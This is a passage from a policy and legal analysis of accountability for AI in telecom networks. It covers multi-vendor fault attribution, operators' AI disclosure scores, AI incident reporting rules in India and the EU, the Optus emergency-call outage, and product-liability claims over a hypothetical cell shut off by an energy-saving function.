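Figetakis and Hussein tested the method on 1,000 artificial data points with two features and two classes, without a simulated network or interacting agents. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 60.5%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary training and 57.9% for the best rival method. In the smallest group, which has 38 data points, 60.5% and 57.9% match 23 and 22 correct answers, so the lead over the rival is probably one data point. Both methods had an average accuracy of 72.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, Figetakis and Hussein report 71.4% for the worst group and 87.9% for the average, without explaining the difference.

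The paper's most important result for accountability, that the audit traced 99% of simulated violations to the responsible AI, is also its least supported. The figure appears in the abstract, but the paper does not show how the researchers measured it and gives no formula for the responsibility index. Each violation in the experiment was a wrong or uncertain prediction by one model, so it was easy to trace because no other model was involved. In a real network, the difficult failures are those that several agents contribute to.

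In a hypothetical case, an operator promises a delay of at most 15 milliseconds, and the normal delay is 10. Vendor A's agent adds 4 milliseconds by putting some radio equipment to sleep to save energy. Vendor B's agent adds another 4 by sending traffic on a longer route around a fault. Either change alone would keep the delay within the limit, but together they raise it to 18 milliseconds.

| Actions | Delay | Target met? |
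|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 ms | Yes |
| A only | 14 ms | Yes |
| B only | 14 ms | Yes |
| Both | 18 ms | No |

A log of what happened contains only the last row. To fill in the others, someone has to replay the events in a digital twin with different actions removed. With ten agents, there would be 1,024 combinations. Averaging over the order of the actions, as SHAP does for a model's inputs, attributes half of the cause to each vendor.

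The shares also depend on whether the operator divides the extra delay or the breach. If B's detour had added 6 milliseconds, B would account for 60% of the extra delay. But B's action alone would then have broken the target and A's alone would not, so the same averaging would give B 100% of the breach. Both calculations are correct, so a contract would have to specify which one counts.

Even if everyone agrees on how much each vendor contributed to a breach, that does not settle who is answerable, because answerability depends on what each party was supposed to do. In the original case, each vendor causes half of the breach. If A had agreed to stop saving energy during repairs, A is at fault. If both agents stayed within the limits that the operator set, the operator is at fault for choosing limits that were unsafe in combination. And if a third vendor's agent should have warned about the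 rising delay but did nothing, a log of actions might not show that failure, even if it mattered most.

The clinic should not have to wait for this argument to end. Its contract is with the operator, which can restore the service first and then use the records to recover money from its vendors, as far as contracts and liability law allow. The proposed log would be useful evidence for this. It identifies the agent and the vendor, but has no field for the person who granted the agent its authority. ITU (2025), in a specification on trust in autonomous networks, calls this role the "trustor", meaning whoever has the authority to let a network govern itself. Without that entry, an index that divides responsibility among the vendors will always assign none to the operator.

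## What operators disclose and which AI failures they report

An operator's engineers can use its records of what its AI did, but subscribers and regulators see only what the operator chooses to publish or must report by law. Large operators publish little about how they govern AI. India now has a standard format for recording telecom AI failures, but its main security and data-protection laws require a report only if the failure also counts as a security incident or a breach of personal data.

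### How operators score on AI transparency

In June, Ranking Digital Rights (2026), which rates companies on privacy and free expression, published its first assessment of telecom companies since 2022. It covered 12 large groups, with 36 questions under 10 indicators on how they govern algorithmic systems, a broad term for software that automates, optimises or personalises decisions. The average score was 15%, according to Ucciferri's *Signal vs. noise*. If every question counted equally, that would equal full marks on five or six questions and nothing on the rest.

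The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* scores companies on evidence from their "disclosed policies and practices". This evidence comes from documents such as privacy policies, annual reports and statements of AI principles, rather than from tests of the network.

| Disclosure | Companies |
|---|---|
| Explicit commitment to human rights in AI | América Móvil, Deutsche Telekom, MTN, Telefónica, Telenor, Vodafone |
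| Process for identifying AI's effects on fundamental rights | Half of the 12 |
| Detailed policy on using or developing AI | Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, Telenor |
| Clear statement that the company trains algorithms on customers' data | Airtel |

Another four companies (AT&T, Axiata, e& and Orange) commit to "AI ethics" or similar principles without basing them on human rights law. Airtel and Ooredoo disclosed neither kind of commitment.

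The three detailed policies are the most useful because an outsider could compare them with what each company does. Deutsche Telekom's policy sets out the steps employees should follow before, during and after developing a new AI function. Telenor's covers who oversees AI, and Telefónica's explains how the company develops and uses it. Most other operators publish short statements of principle that don't describe internal rules.

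The companies have made no progress since 2022 in disclosing how customers can control the use of their data to develop algorithms. Deutsche Telekom has a detailed policy but does not appear to state whether it uses customers' data for this. Airtel and Axiata have financial businesses, where AI may help decide who gets a loan, but neither has a comprehensive policy on how it uses and develops such systems.

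A larger survey found much the same. Ucciferri notes that the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social impact, gave 75 telecom companies an average score of 13% for disclosure about AI governance, and that two-thirds of them scored zero. The rest must therefore have averaged about 39%. The two results are not fully independent, because Ranking Digital Rights belonged to the Alliance from 2024 to 2026 and contributed to its research.

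### What a low score means

A company can raise its score by publishing a better document without changing anything in its network. Deutsche Telekom's policy sets rules for its engineers, but publishing it does not show that they follow them. An operator with an excellent policy could still run a spam filter that mislabels clinics as spam.

A low score does not show harm either. Airtel is the only company that clearly discloses that it trains algorithms on customers' data, but others may do so without disclosing it. Airtel has no published human rights commitment for AI, yet its spam warnings have probably protected many people from fraud.

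Scores also depend on the questions asked. Vodafone's overall score fell from 52% in 2019 to 42% in 2020, when Ranking Digital Rights added questions about algorithms and targeted advertising. Most companies' scores dropped that year for the same reason, so the drops don't show that the companies had started treating their customers worse.

A low score does show that subscribers have little published evidence for trusting an operator. Better policies would fill only part of this gap, because a business that depends on the phone would learn more from how often an operator's filter flags legitimate calls, or how many wrong blocks the operator reversed, than from a statement of principles. None of the disclosures Ucciferri describes is a measured error rate.

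### What counts as a telecom AI incident

Reports to regulators could supply some of this evidence if they covered the right events. Agarwal and Nene (2026), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, propose a legal definition. An event would count as a telecommunications AI incident if the use of AI in a network or service led, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

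- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
- harm to people, property or the environment

The event need not be malicious. Agarwal and Nene sort incidents into three groups according to how they relate to existing law.

| Group | Example |
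|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident | An attacker sends misleading inputs to an AI intrusion detector to get past it |
| Data-protection incident | A customer-service chatbot reveals private information |
| Neither | After an outage, AI puts repairs in the wrong order and delays service for people who urgently need it |

The line between cybersecurity incidents and other AI failures is not always clear. Agarwal and Nene classify an AI-controlled firewall blocking legitimate traffic as a cybersecurity incident, but they describe a spam filter blocking legitimate calls as a problem of fairness and service quality. An operator that runs both systems could reasonably ask why only the firewall's mistake is reportable.

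The definition is also very broad. A wrong spam label arguably counts as an unpredictable outcome in an automated process. Airtel's system issues about 150 million warnings a day, so a 1% error rate would produce 1.5 million incidents a day. Agarwal and Nene would require reports only for high-risk incidents, but they leave regulators to decide which incidents are high-risk, and in practice that decision would matter more than the definition.

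### Why a biased or worsening model goes unreported

Agarwal and Nene borrow an example from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body for radio networks. Base stations can use AI for beamforming, which means aiming their signal at a phone. Suppose engineers train the model mostly on data from people walking diagonally across a square, then test it on more data from the same path. The model passes the test but may serve people elsewhere in the square badly.

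Indian law probably would not require the operator to report this. The telecom cybersecurity rules of 2024 require a report within six hours, but only for an event with a "real or potential risk on telecom cyber security". Older rules from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity response team, are broad enough to cover a complete network outage caused by AI, but not service that is slow but still working. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies only if the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data is compromised. In the square, nobody broke into the network and no data leaked.

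These rules are even harder to apply to a model that gets worse over time. Suppose a capacity controller gives a village 10 Mbit/s in January, 9 in March and 6 in August because traffic has changed since the controller was trained. The village's phones still work. Even if the law covered this failure, a six-hour deadline would have no obvious starting point, because the model got worse gradually.

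Agarwal and Nene identify four gaps in Indian law:

- Telecom rules focus on cybersecurity and hardly recognise the operational risks of AI.
- Broader rules cover an AI failure only if it also causes a security violation or a data breach.
- Lawmakers did not design these rules for the ways in which complex, autonomous systems fail.
- Existing reports help authorities contain an immediate threat but do little to help the industry learn from a wider range of failures.

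Even if operators had to report more kinds of failure, closing the last gap would still require someone to compare the reports and tell other operators what to change.

### Proposals for India

Agarwal and Nene want India to add AI incidents to its existing telecom rules instead of waiting for a general AI law. Operators would have to report high-risk failures, and customers could submit reports voluntarily. An existing body, such as the standards centre TEC or the regulator TRAI, would keep a database and penalise operators that failed to comply. Operators would regularly assess the risks of their AI systems, and the tests that telecom equipment must pass before sale would cover fairness and robustness. Agarwal and Nene also propose a common classification, confidential reporting, incentives to report and cooperation through the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency.

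Agarwal and Nene warn that a government department could have conflicts of interest, and TEC belongs to the Department of Telecommunications, which runs the face recognition system ASTR and has not published the system's error rates. If TEC kept the database, reports of ASTR's mistakes would go to the department responsible for them. TRAI would be more independent in handling those reports, but it has its own stake in AI spam detection because it ordered operators to use it. Agarwal works for the department, though the paper presents his personal views.

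TRAI had proposed a broader approach three years earlier. Its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) called for one framework for all industries, with legally binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people. An independent authority would write the rules, advised by a body of officials, companies and experts. TRAI suggested doing the authority's work itself, to avoid creating too many regulators.

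A table in TRAI's recommendations suggests how duties might vary with risk. High-risk uses, such as systems that deal with public health, would have to follow all five principles of responsible AI, including fairness and accountability. Low-risk uses, such as chatbots, would have to follow only the principle of transparency and explainability. TRAI does not place spam labels in either category. If the labels counted as low-risk, operators would have to explain them, but the principle of accountability would not apply.

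The authority's proposed functions did not include collecting reports of AI failures. A summary TRAI (2023) released the same day also urged the government to use more AI to check how many mobile connections people hold and to detect spam. India has since moved ahead with both uses, but Agarwal and Nene still describe it as having no general AI law.

### A standard form for recording failures

Public databases of AI incidents contain little about telecoms. Two of the best known rely largely on public submissions, and a third, from the OECD, is compiled from news reports. Neither method is likely to pick up a fault that an operator fixed without telling the public.

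The databases also record different things. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which together held more than 1,700 incidents in September 2024. Neither had a field for the AI system's version or for the incident's severity or cause. AIAAIC also listed smog from gas turbines at a data centre, which may be a harm of the AI industry but is not an AI system failure.

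The proposed record has 30 fields, covering what happened, where, which application was involved, who developed and deployed it, who was affected, the cause, and eight types of harm. Four fields about the person submitting the report are hidden from the public. A separate classification gives standard categories for telecom and other digital infrastructure. The table shows one possible way to apply it to the Cloudflare outage and to an invented case of a clinic whose number is wrongly labelled as spam.

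| Field | Cloudflare outage | Clinic labelled as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | Network disruption | AI mismanagement |
| Affected system | Cloud infrastructure | No obvious category |
| Severity | High or critical | Low |
| Cause | AI misconfiguration or human error | Unknown to the clinic |
| Harm | Economic, reputational | Economic, reputational |

The severity scale mostly reflects how much of the network fails. A nationwide outage rates as critical and a brief slowdown as low. A wrong face match that left someone without a phone number for weeks would probably also rate as low, though the harm to that person could be serious. The record has no separate fields for the number of people affected, the length of the failure or whether anyone put it right, so a regulator could count incidents but would struggle to compare their harm.

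### What India had adopted by late 2026

TEC turned this work into an official standard. On 24 December 2025, *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) reported its release. On 24 April 2026, The Gazette of India (2026) published a notice that brought the standard into effect under the Telecommunications Act. The notice contains no duty to report AI incidents and no penalty for keeping them secret.

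TEC's head, Syed Tausif Abbas, told a summit in February that the standard was "not mandatory", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026). He compared it to the early days of computer security, when organisations began collecting incident data only after attacks had started. He also said the standard does not tell operators how to fix a problem.

At the same session, Mathan Babu Kasilingam, a security and privacy officer at Vodafone's Indian business, said operators had started to record AI errors internally. If so, the voluntary standard may mainly change the format of records that the public still cannot see. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes the government's plan to create a central database. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public telecom database that uses the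 standard.

India is also promoting the format abroad. It proposed a related ITU standard for cable broadband networks in September 2025, and *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (Department of Telecommunications, India, 2026) shows that the text was still a draft in June 2026. CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks* explains that the ITU has already adopted a standard for monitoring AI in these networks, including the AI's long-term accuracy. Operators need such monitoring because they cannot report that a model is getting worse until they notice it.

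Other groups are also working on formats. In July 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project on what AI incident reports should contain. TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way to Report AI* describes a proposal, backed by Nvidia, Cisco and others, for AI agents. If companies adopt different formats, their reports will be as hard to combine as the databases that Agarwal and Nene compared.

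### Serious incidents in Europe and ordinary outages

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

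Ordinary outage reporting starts from the loss of service, whatever caused it. An operator can often count the customers who were cut off before it knows why. To report an AI incident, it also has to establish that AI was involved, which its logs may not show. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, requires telecom providers to report incidents within 24 hours, according to the compliance company Modulos.

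For an AI system assumed to be high-risk, the table compares the AI Act with a hypothetical outage rule that requires a report whenever 30,000 people lose service for half an hour.

| Failure | Outage rule | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts down a city's network for three hours, and engineers restore it | Report | Probably no report, unless it causes another serious harm |
| AI switches off one rural mast, and someone dies because they cannot call an ambulance | No report | Report |
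| A model gradually slows service in villages | No report | Probably no report |
| A model gives an ethnic minority slower service, in breach of EU equality law | No report | Probably report |

The word "irreversible" excludes most network failures, since engineers usually restore service. Agarwal and Nene argue that the Act's threshold is therefore too high to cover worsening models and discriminatory service. They are probably right about worsening models but may be too pessimistic about discrimination, because a breach of fundamental rights can count as serious even when the network keeps working. Slow service in villages would still be unlikely to qualify unless it broke a law that protects those rights.

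Regulators could easily add a question to existing outage forms about whether AI made or recommended the change that caused the failure. The answers would show how often AI contributes to outages. To find failures that don't cut anyone off, regulators would need another method, such as regularly comparing service between areas.

### Shared lessons and the fear of reporting

Operators often buy AI from the same suppliers, so a fault at one operator may soon appear at another. A detailed public report, like Cloudflare's on its 2025 outage, lets other companies fix the same weakness before it causes a failure.

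Companies still have reasons to stay silent. Agarwal and Nene mention damage to reputation, legal consequences, the exposure of sensitive data, and competitors that use others' reports without contributing their own.

Reporting can also make a careful operator look bad. Suppose two operators each have 50 AI failures a year. One monitors its systems closely and reports 40, while the other notices only 5. A public ranking by number of reported incidents would favor the second operator, which knows less about its network. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing causes and remedies instead of a ranking, and by checking a sample of each operator's records for failures it missed.

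Operators may overestimate how much disclosure would harm their reputations. Cloudflare published its account on the day of the outage and still added a record number of paying customers that quarter. But the outage was already public, so explaining it added little risk. An operator takes a bigger risk when it reveals a bias in its network that the public hasn't noticed.

Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary reports are not enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In transport, boards investigate the causes of accidents, and their findings lead to safety measures. CSET recommends compulsory reports for certain incidents, voluntary reports for others, a way for the public to report incidents, and an independent body to investigate the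 most significant failures. Public reports are especially important in telecoms because a wrongly labelled caller may notice a mistake that the operator has counted as a success.

Agarwal and Nene suggest protecting companies from liability when they report in good faith. This could lead companies to report more failures, and it does subscribers little harm if it only shields an operator from punishment for the act of reporting. But if the protection extends to claims over the failure itself, it could leave subscribers without compensation.

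Their proposal to hide the reporting company's identity involves a similar trade-off. Engineers elsewhere can learn from an anonymous account of a faulty spam filter, so it is reasonable to leave out the company's name to protect its security and reputation. But a clinic whose calls went unanswered needs to know whether the filter was its own operator's. An anonymous database would not include that information, so the operator would have to notify the clinic separately.

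## Legal responsibility when network AI causes harm

A failure report, even a public one, does not compensate anyone who was harmed. When a network's AI injures someone, the law has to settle who answers to the regulator, who compensates the injured person, and who finally bears the cost. These can be three different companies.

### A cell that was switched off

In an invented case, an energy-saving function switches off the cell that serves a mountain road at 01:00, because its forecast shows almost no network traffic before 05:00. No other operator covers the road. At 02:20 a motorcyclist crashes. A passing driver tries to call an ambulance, but his phone has no signal, and he has to drive 25 minutes to get one. The rider loses a leg that surgeons could probably have saved if the ambulance had come sooner.

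The operator had turned the function on across the region. A vendor sold the function as part of the base stations, and a model supplier trained the model it uses to forecast traffic and estimate whether neighbouring cells would still cover the area. The driver is the operator's subscriber, but the rider has no contract with any of these companies.

At first nobody knows which of these faults occurred:

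- The operator left the cell off a list of cells that must stay on.
- The vendor's software ignored the list.
- The model wrongly estimated that the next cell reached the road.

The traffic forecast was fine, since there was only one call to carry. None of the companies caused the crash, so the legal argument is about the harm to the leg.

### How Australia is holding Optus to account

No court appears to have decided a case about harm caused by network AI. The closest real incident is the failure of emergency calls at Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, in September 2025. Nobody has attributed it to AI, but it shows what a regulator can do when emergency calls fail.

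*Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a Surfing Complexity blog post on the independent review of the outage, describes how the fault happened. Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter traffic inside the network. The first 15 upgrades went well. For the sixteenth, engineers took the firewall out of service without rerouting its traffic. Ordinary calls were rerouted automatically, but calls to Triple Zero (000), the emergency number, were not.

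The failure lasted about 14 hours. Of 605 emergency calls, 455 appear not to have connected, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. Optus has linked two deaths to the outage, and coroners are still investigating. DITRDCSA, the department responsible for communications, gave an earlier count of three deaths in its *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary hearing. According to the same statement, Optus told the department on the afternoon of the outage that the fault was fixed and might have affected up to 10 calls. The department learned the full impact a day later.

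The review found at least 10 mistakes. Manekar and Lahiri (2025) report in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia chose and approved the wrong method. Three reviewers at Nokia didn't notice that a step was missing. Alerts went off during the work, but nobody investigated them properly. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in some regions.

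The review blamed carelessness and failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers did follow the procedure they had been given, and that the review never established why someone had chosen it. One engineer had isolated the firewall as a precaution. The objection matters for preventing another outage but matters less for Optus's legal position, because the operator's duty does not depend on whether any engineer was careless.

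In July 2026 the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of the company's duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where that service takes over. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total, but the court could order far less. After an earlier outage in November 2023, Optus companies paid just over A$12 million in penalties without a court case, and ACMA gives the recurrence as one reason for going to court this time.

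ACMA can also compel an operator to hand over outage logs, internal communications and risk assessments, according to an Australian Department of Infrastructure document. In late 2025 it directed Optus to provide information about how it tests for outages before changing its systems, as described in ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026).

There appears to be no judgment as of early December 2026. The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026) reports that another Optus fault on 11 September disrupted voice calls, including some emergency calls, in three states for 76 minutes.

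The court case will not compensate the callers or their families, because any penalties go to the government. In September 2026, a Senate committee recommended that people affected by outages get compensation automatically. It also called for compulsory reliability standards, with substantial penalties for companies that miss them.

### Who answers to the regulator for the mountain road

The operator is legally responsible when AI in its network causes harm. In the EU, the telecoms code of 2018 requires countries to ensure that voice providers take "all necessary measures" for uninterrupted access to emergency services. Buying the software from another company does not release the operator from this duty. In Australia, the regulator ACMA likewise sued Optus but not Nokia, although the review criticised both.

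The European wording gives the operator more room to argue than the Australian duty to carry the call. If the operator had kept a proper list and the vendor's software ignored it, the operator could say that it had taken all necessary measures. A regulator might answer that testing the software on one remote cell was also necessary.

The operator could also argue that the road had no coverage that night. Mobile networks have always had gaps, and the duty to connect emergency calls does not normally require a mast on every road. But switching off a road's only cell without warning is different from never covering the road, because people who drive there every day have reason to rely on the signal.

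Evidence would be a bigger problem for the regulator. Investigators could count Optus's failed calls because those calls reached its network. A cell that is switched off records no calls, so the only trace of the driver's attempt may be on his phone. If he had not come forward, neither the operator nor the regulator would know that anyone had needed it. A regulator that waits for complaints will miss most such failures, but it could find them by comparing the operator's switch-off times with a map of places that have no other coverage.

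Switching off a cell can sometimes help emergency callers. Phones can use any available network for an emergency call, but they may stay attached to a base station that is still transmitting after losing its link to the core network. According to the Australian Government's response, a review after the 2023 outage recommended a specific duty to "wilt" such towers, which means turning off their signal so that phones look for another network. The energy-saving function did harm because there was no other network to find, so its safety depends partly on competitors' coverage, which the operator's own data may not include.

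### When European law treats network AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which covers public telecom networks. Under the Commission's current reading, even software that can cut off emergency calls probably falls outside this category.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on the categories, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the conditions for infrastructure, all of which must hold:

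- The provider intends the system to be used as a safety component.
- Its use concerns the management and operation of the infrastructure.
- The government has designated the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large national operator and not at a small one that the government has not designated.

Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The European Commission's example of a high-risk system in this field is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include software for optimising a network, predicting its load or managing trouble tickets. Software used solely for cybersecurity is also excluded. An energy-saving function looks like optimisation, so it would not be high-risk, nor would most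 schedulers and predictive-maintenance tools that only advise engineers.

The rider's lawyer would counter that the energy-saving function is a safety component because its failure endangered someone. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. Only the second ground could apply here, since the function's purpose is to save energy. The operator's lawyer would reply that the draft guidelines specifically exclude network optimisation, and that the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, refers to risks to life and health "at large scale", which hardly describes one dark road. The operator has the better argument under the draft guidelines, but they do not bind the courts.

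An AI system that checked emergency coverage before any cell went to sleep would be more likely to count as high-risk, because its purpose would be to prevent harm. The safeguard might therefore carry heavier legal duties than the sleep function it checks. An operator can avoid this by using a fixed rule that never lets the last cell in an area switch off, which Ericsson recommends anyway, because a simple rule written by engineers is not AI under the Act.

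If the function were high-risk, the vendor would be the provider and the operator the deployer, with these main duties:

| Stage | Provider (vendor) | Deployer (operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks, use suitable training data, test the system, write instructions, complete a conformity assessment | Assign competent people to oversee the system |
| In use | Monitor the system's performance | Follow the instructions, use suitable input data, keep logs for at least six months |
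| After a problem | Correct or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Stop using the system if it presents a risk and inform the provider and authorities |

The model supplier would have to give the vendor the information and technical access it needs, under a written agreement. An operator that built the function itself would have both sets of duties. Either company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

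The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them days before they would have started. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the delay should leave time for the necessary standards and support.

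The delay may last much longer for existing networks. McCann FitzGerald explains that high-risk systems in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. An operator could install the function earlier in 2027 and run it for years without having to meet any of the duties in the table.

The same amendment narrows what counts as a safety component. Functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically be high-risk, provided that their failure poses no risk to health or safety. That condition would help the rider, but the provisions seem to concern AI in regulated products more than AI in infrastructure. They also apply only from August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

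### What the rider can claim under product liability law

Compensation follows separate rules. The rider could sue the operator for negligence, but she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused her to lose her leg. National laws differ on all three points. In the United States, federal law gives mobile operators at least as much protection from claims over emergency calls as state law gives local landline companies, which makes such claims harder there.

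Her claim against the vendor or the model supplier could be easier, because under product liability law she does not have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. However, a substantial software change can bring an older product under the new rules.

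The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a base station or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both can be liable, so the rider could sue both the vendor and the model supplier. Services themselves are not products, so the operator is not liable under the directive just for providing a poor connection. The operator becomes a manufacturer if it developed the function for its own use or substantially modified the vendor's version. An operator that retrains a bought-in model may therefore take on more liability than one that uses it unchanged.

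A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning, and its effect on connected products. Software that ignores a list of cells that must stay on seems defective. It is less clear whether a model that misjudges coverage is defective, because no radio model is right everywhere. In that case, it may be better to ask whether the vendor should have let the software switch off the last cell on a road based on one uncertain estimate.

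The rider would have no access to the software or the logs. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume that the product was defective in several situations:

- **A defendant withholds evidence** that the court ordered it to disclose.
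- **The product breaks a mandatory safety rule** meant to prevent this kind of harm. If the function were high-risk and broke the AI Act's rules, this might help her. Because it probably isn't, the Commission's narrow definition also weakens her claim for compensation.
- **An obvious malfunction** during foreseeable use caused the damage. A cell that goes to sleep on a quiet night looks normal, so this is unlikely to help.

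When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. This could matter a great deal when nobody can interpret how a model works. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

Her claim could still fail over whether the defect caused her injury. The vendor might argue that she would have lost the leg even if the ambulance had left 25 minutes earlier, which is a question for doctors rather than software experts. It might also argue that the crash caused the injury and its product merely failed to summon help. Courts have not yet applied the new directive to a case like this, so it is hard to predict how they would treat a product that failed to carry a rescue call.

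The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, or discrimination or privacy violations in themselves. Most of the harm that network AI causes is of these excluded kinds, so the clinic that loses patients because of a spam label, the shop cut off by Cloudflare and the villagers with slow service would have no claim under the directive.

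### The directive the EU withdrew

The directive does not give these advantages to the rider's negligence claim against the operator. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, partly to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did or failed to do. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

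The proposal would have helped the rider less than it first appears. It let courts order disclosure only for high-risk systems, and for other systems the presumption applied only if a court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. She would also have needed to show the operator's fault before using the presumption. If the operator had left the cell off its list, that fault would have been hard to discover, and the proposal would not have given her access to the list.

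### Who bears the cost in the end

Suppose the rider's damages are €600,000. The operator pays the vendor €40,000 a year for the function, and their contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. Unlike many contracts, it has no exception for personal injury.

If the rider sues the operator and wins, the operator can recover only €40,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor's software was at fault. If she sues the vendor under product liability law instead, the vendor owes her the full €600,000, because a contract between two companies cannot limit her claim. So how much each company ends up paying can depend on which one she sues.

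| Fault | Her best claim | Who probably bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator left the cell off the list | Negligence, against the operator | The operator |
| The vendor's software ignored the list | Product liability, against the vendor | The vendor |
| The model misjudged coverage | Product liability, against the vendor and the model supplier | Depends on their contract and national law |

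In the last row, the vendor and the model supplier would each owe the rider the whole sum, although she could collect it only once. If one company goes bankrupt, the other has to pay. Whichever pays can then seek a share from the other. The model supplier may have a defence if the vendor's design was at fault, for example if the supplier had warned that its estimates were unreliable in the mountains.

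Dividing the final cost requires both tracing the failure, which is a technical problem, and choosing a principle for assigning responsibility. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes two. A role-based model assigns duties in advance, in a table of who is responsible and who is accountable in each situation. A causal model assigns responsibility afterwards, based on whether each party had control and what it knew. In its stricter form, a party is responsible only if it acted freely and actually knew the relevant facts. In its negligence form, it is enough that the party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it.

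None of the three companies knew that the road had no signal, so none would be responsible under the stricter form. Under the negligence form, the vendor and the operator could be responsible, because both could have foreseen that a wrong estimate would someday leave a road uncovered. The proposal is general and doesn't describe any country's law, but its role-based version would suit this contract well. A clause naming who maintains the list and who tests that the software obeys it would have prevented much of the dispute and perhaps the accident.

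Optus and Nokia show how poorly companies may prepare for questions of legal responsibility. The review described their relationship as transactional and suggested that Optus consider a partnership for complex work. Whether Optus could recover any of a penalty from Nokia would depend on their contract and on whether the law lets a company pass on such a penalty.

### Rights over automated decisions

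Some network decisions concern a particular person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

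This right probably does not help the rider, because the function made a decision about a cell, not about her, and may have used only traffic totals. It would be more useful to someone whose phone number an AI system had disconnected. It is less clear whether the right covers a spam label. A dentist who works alone could try to rely on it, but she would have to show that the label significantly affected her. A clinic run as a company has no such right because the regulation protects only people.

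A telecom case has clarified what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had judged her unable to pay. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

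In an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A supplier in Europe that scored phone numbers for fraud might therefore have to explain its scores to people it had never dealt with, if banks mostly followed them. That would address a problem seen with India's fraud indicator, where a bank cannot explain a score it did not calculate.

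The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but this right does not cover systems in critical infrastructure. The rider therefore could not use it even if the energy-saving function were high-risk.

### Ten countries and two views of the law

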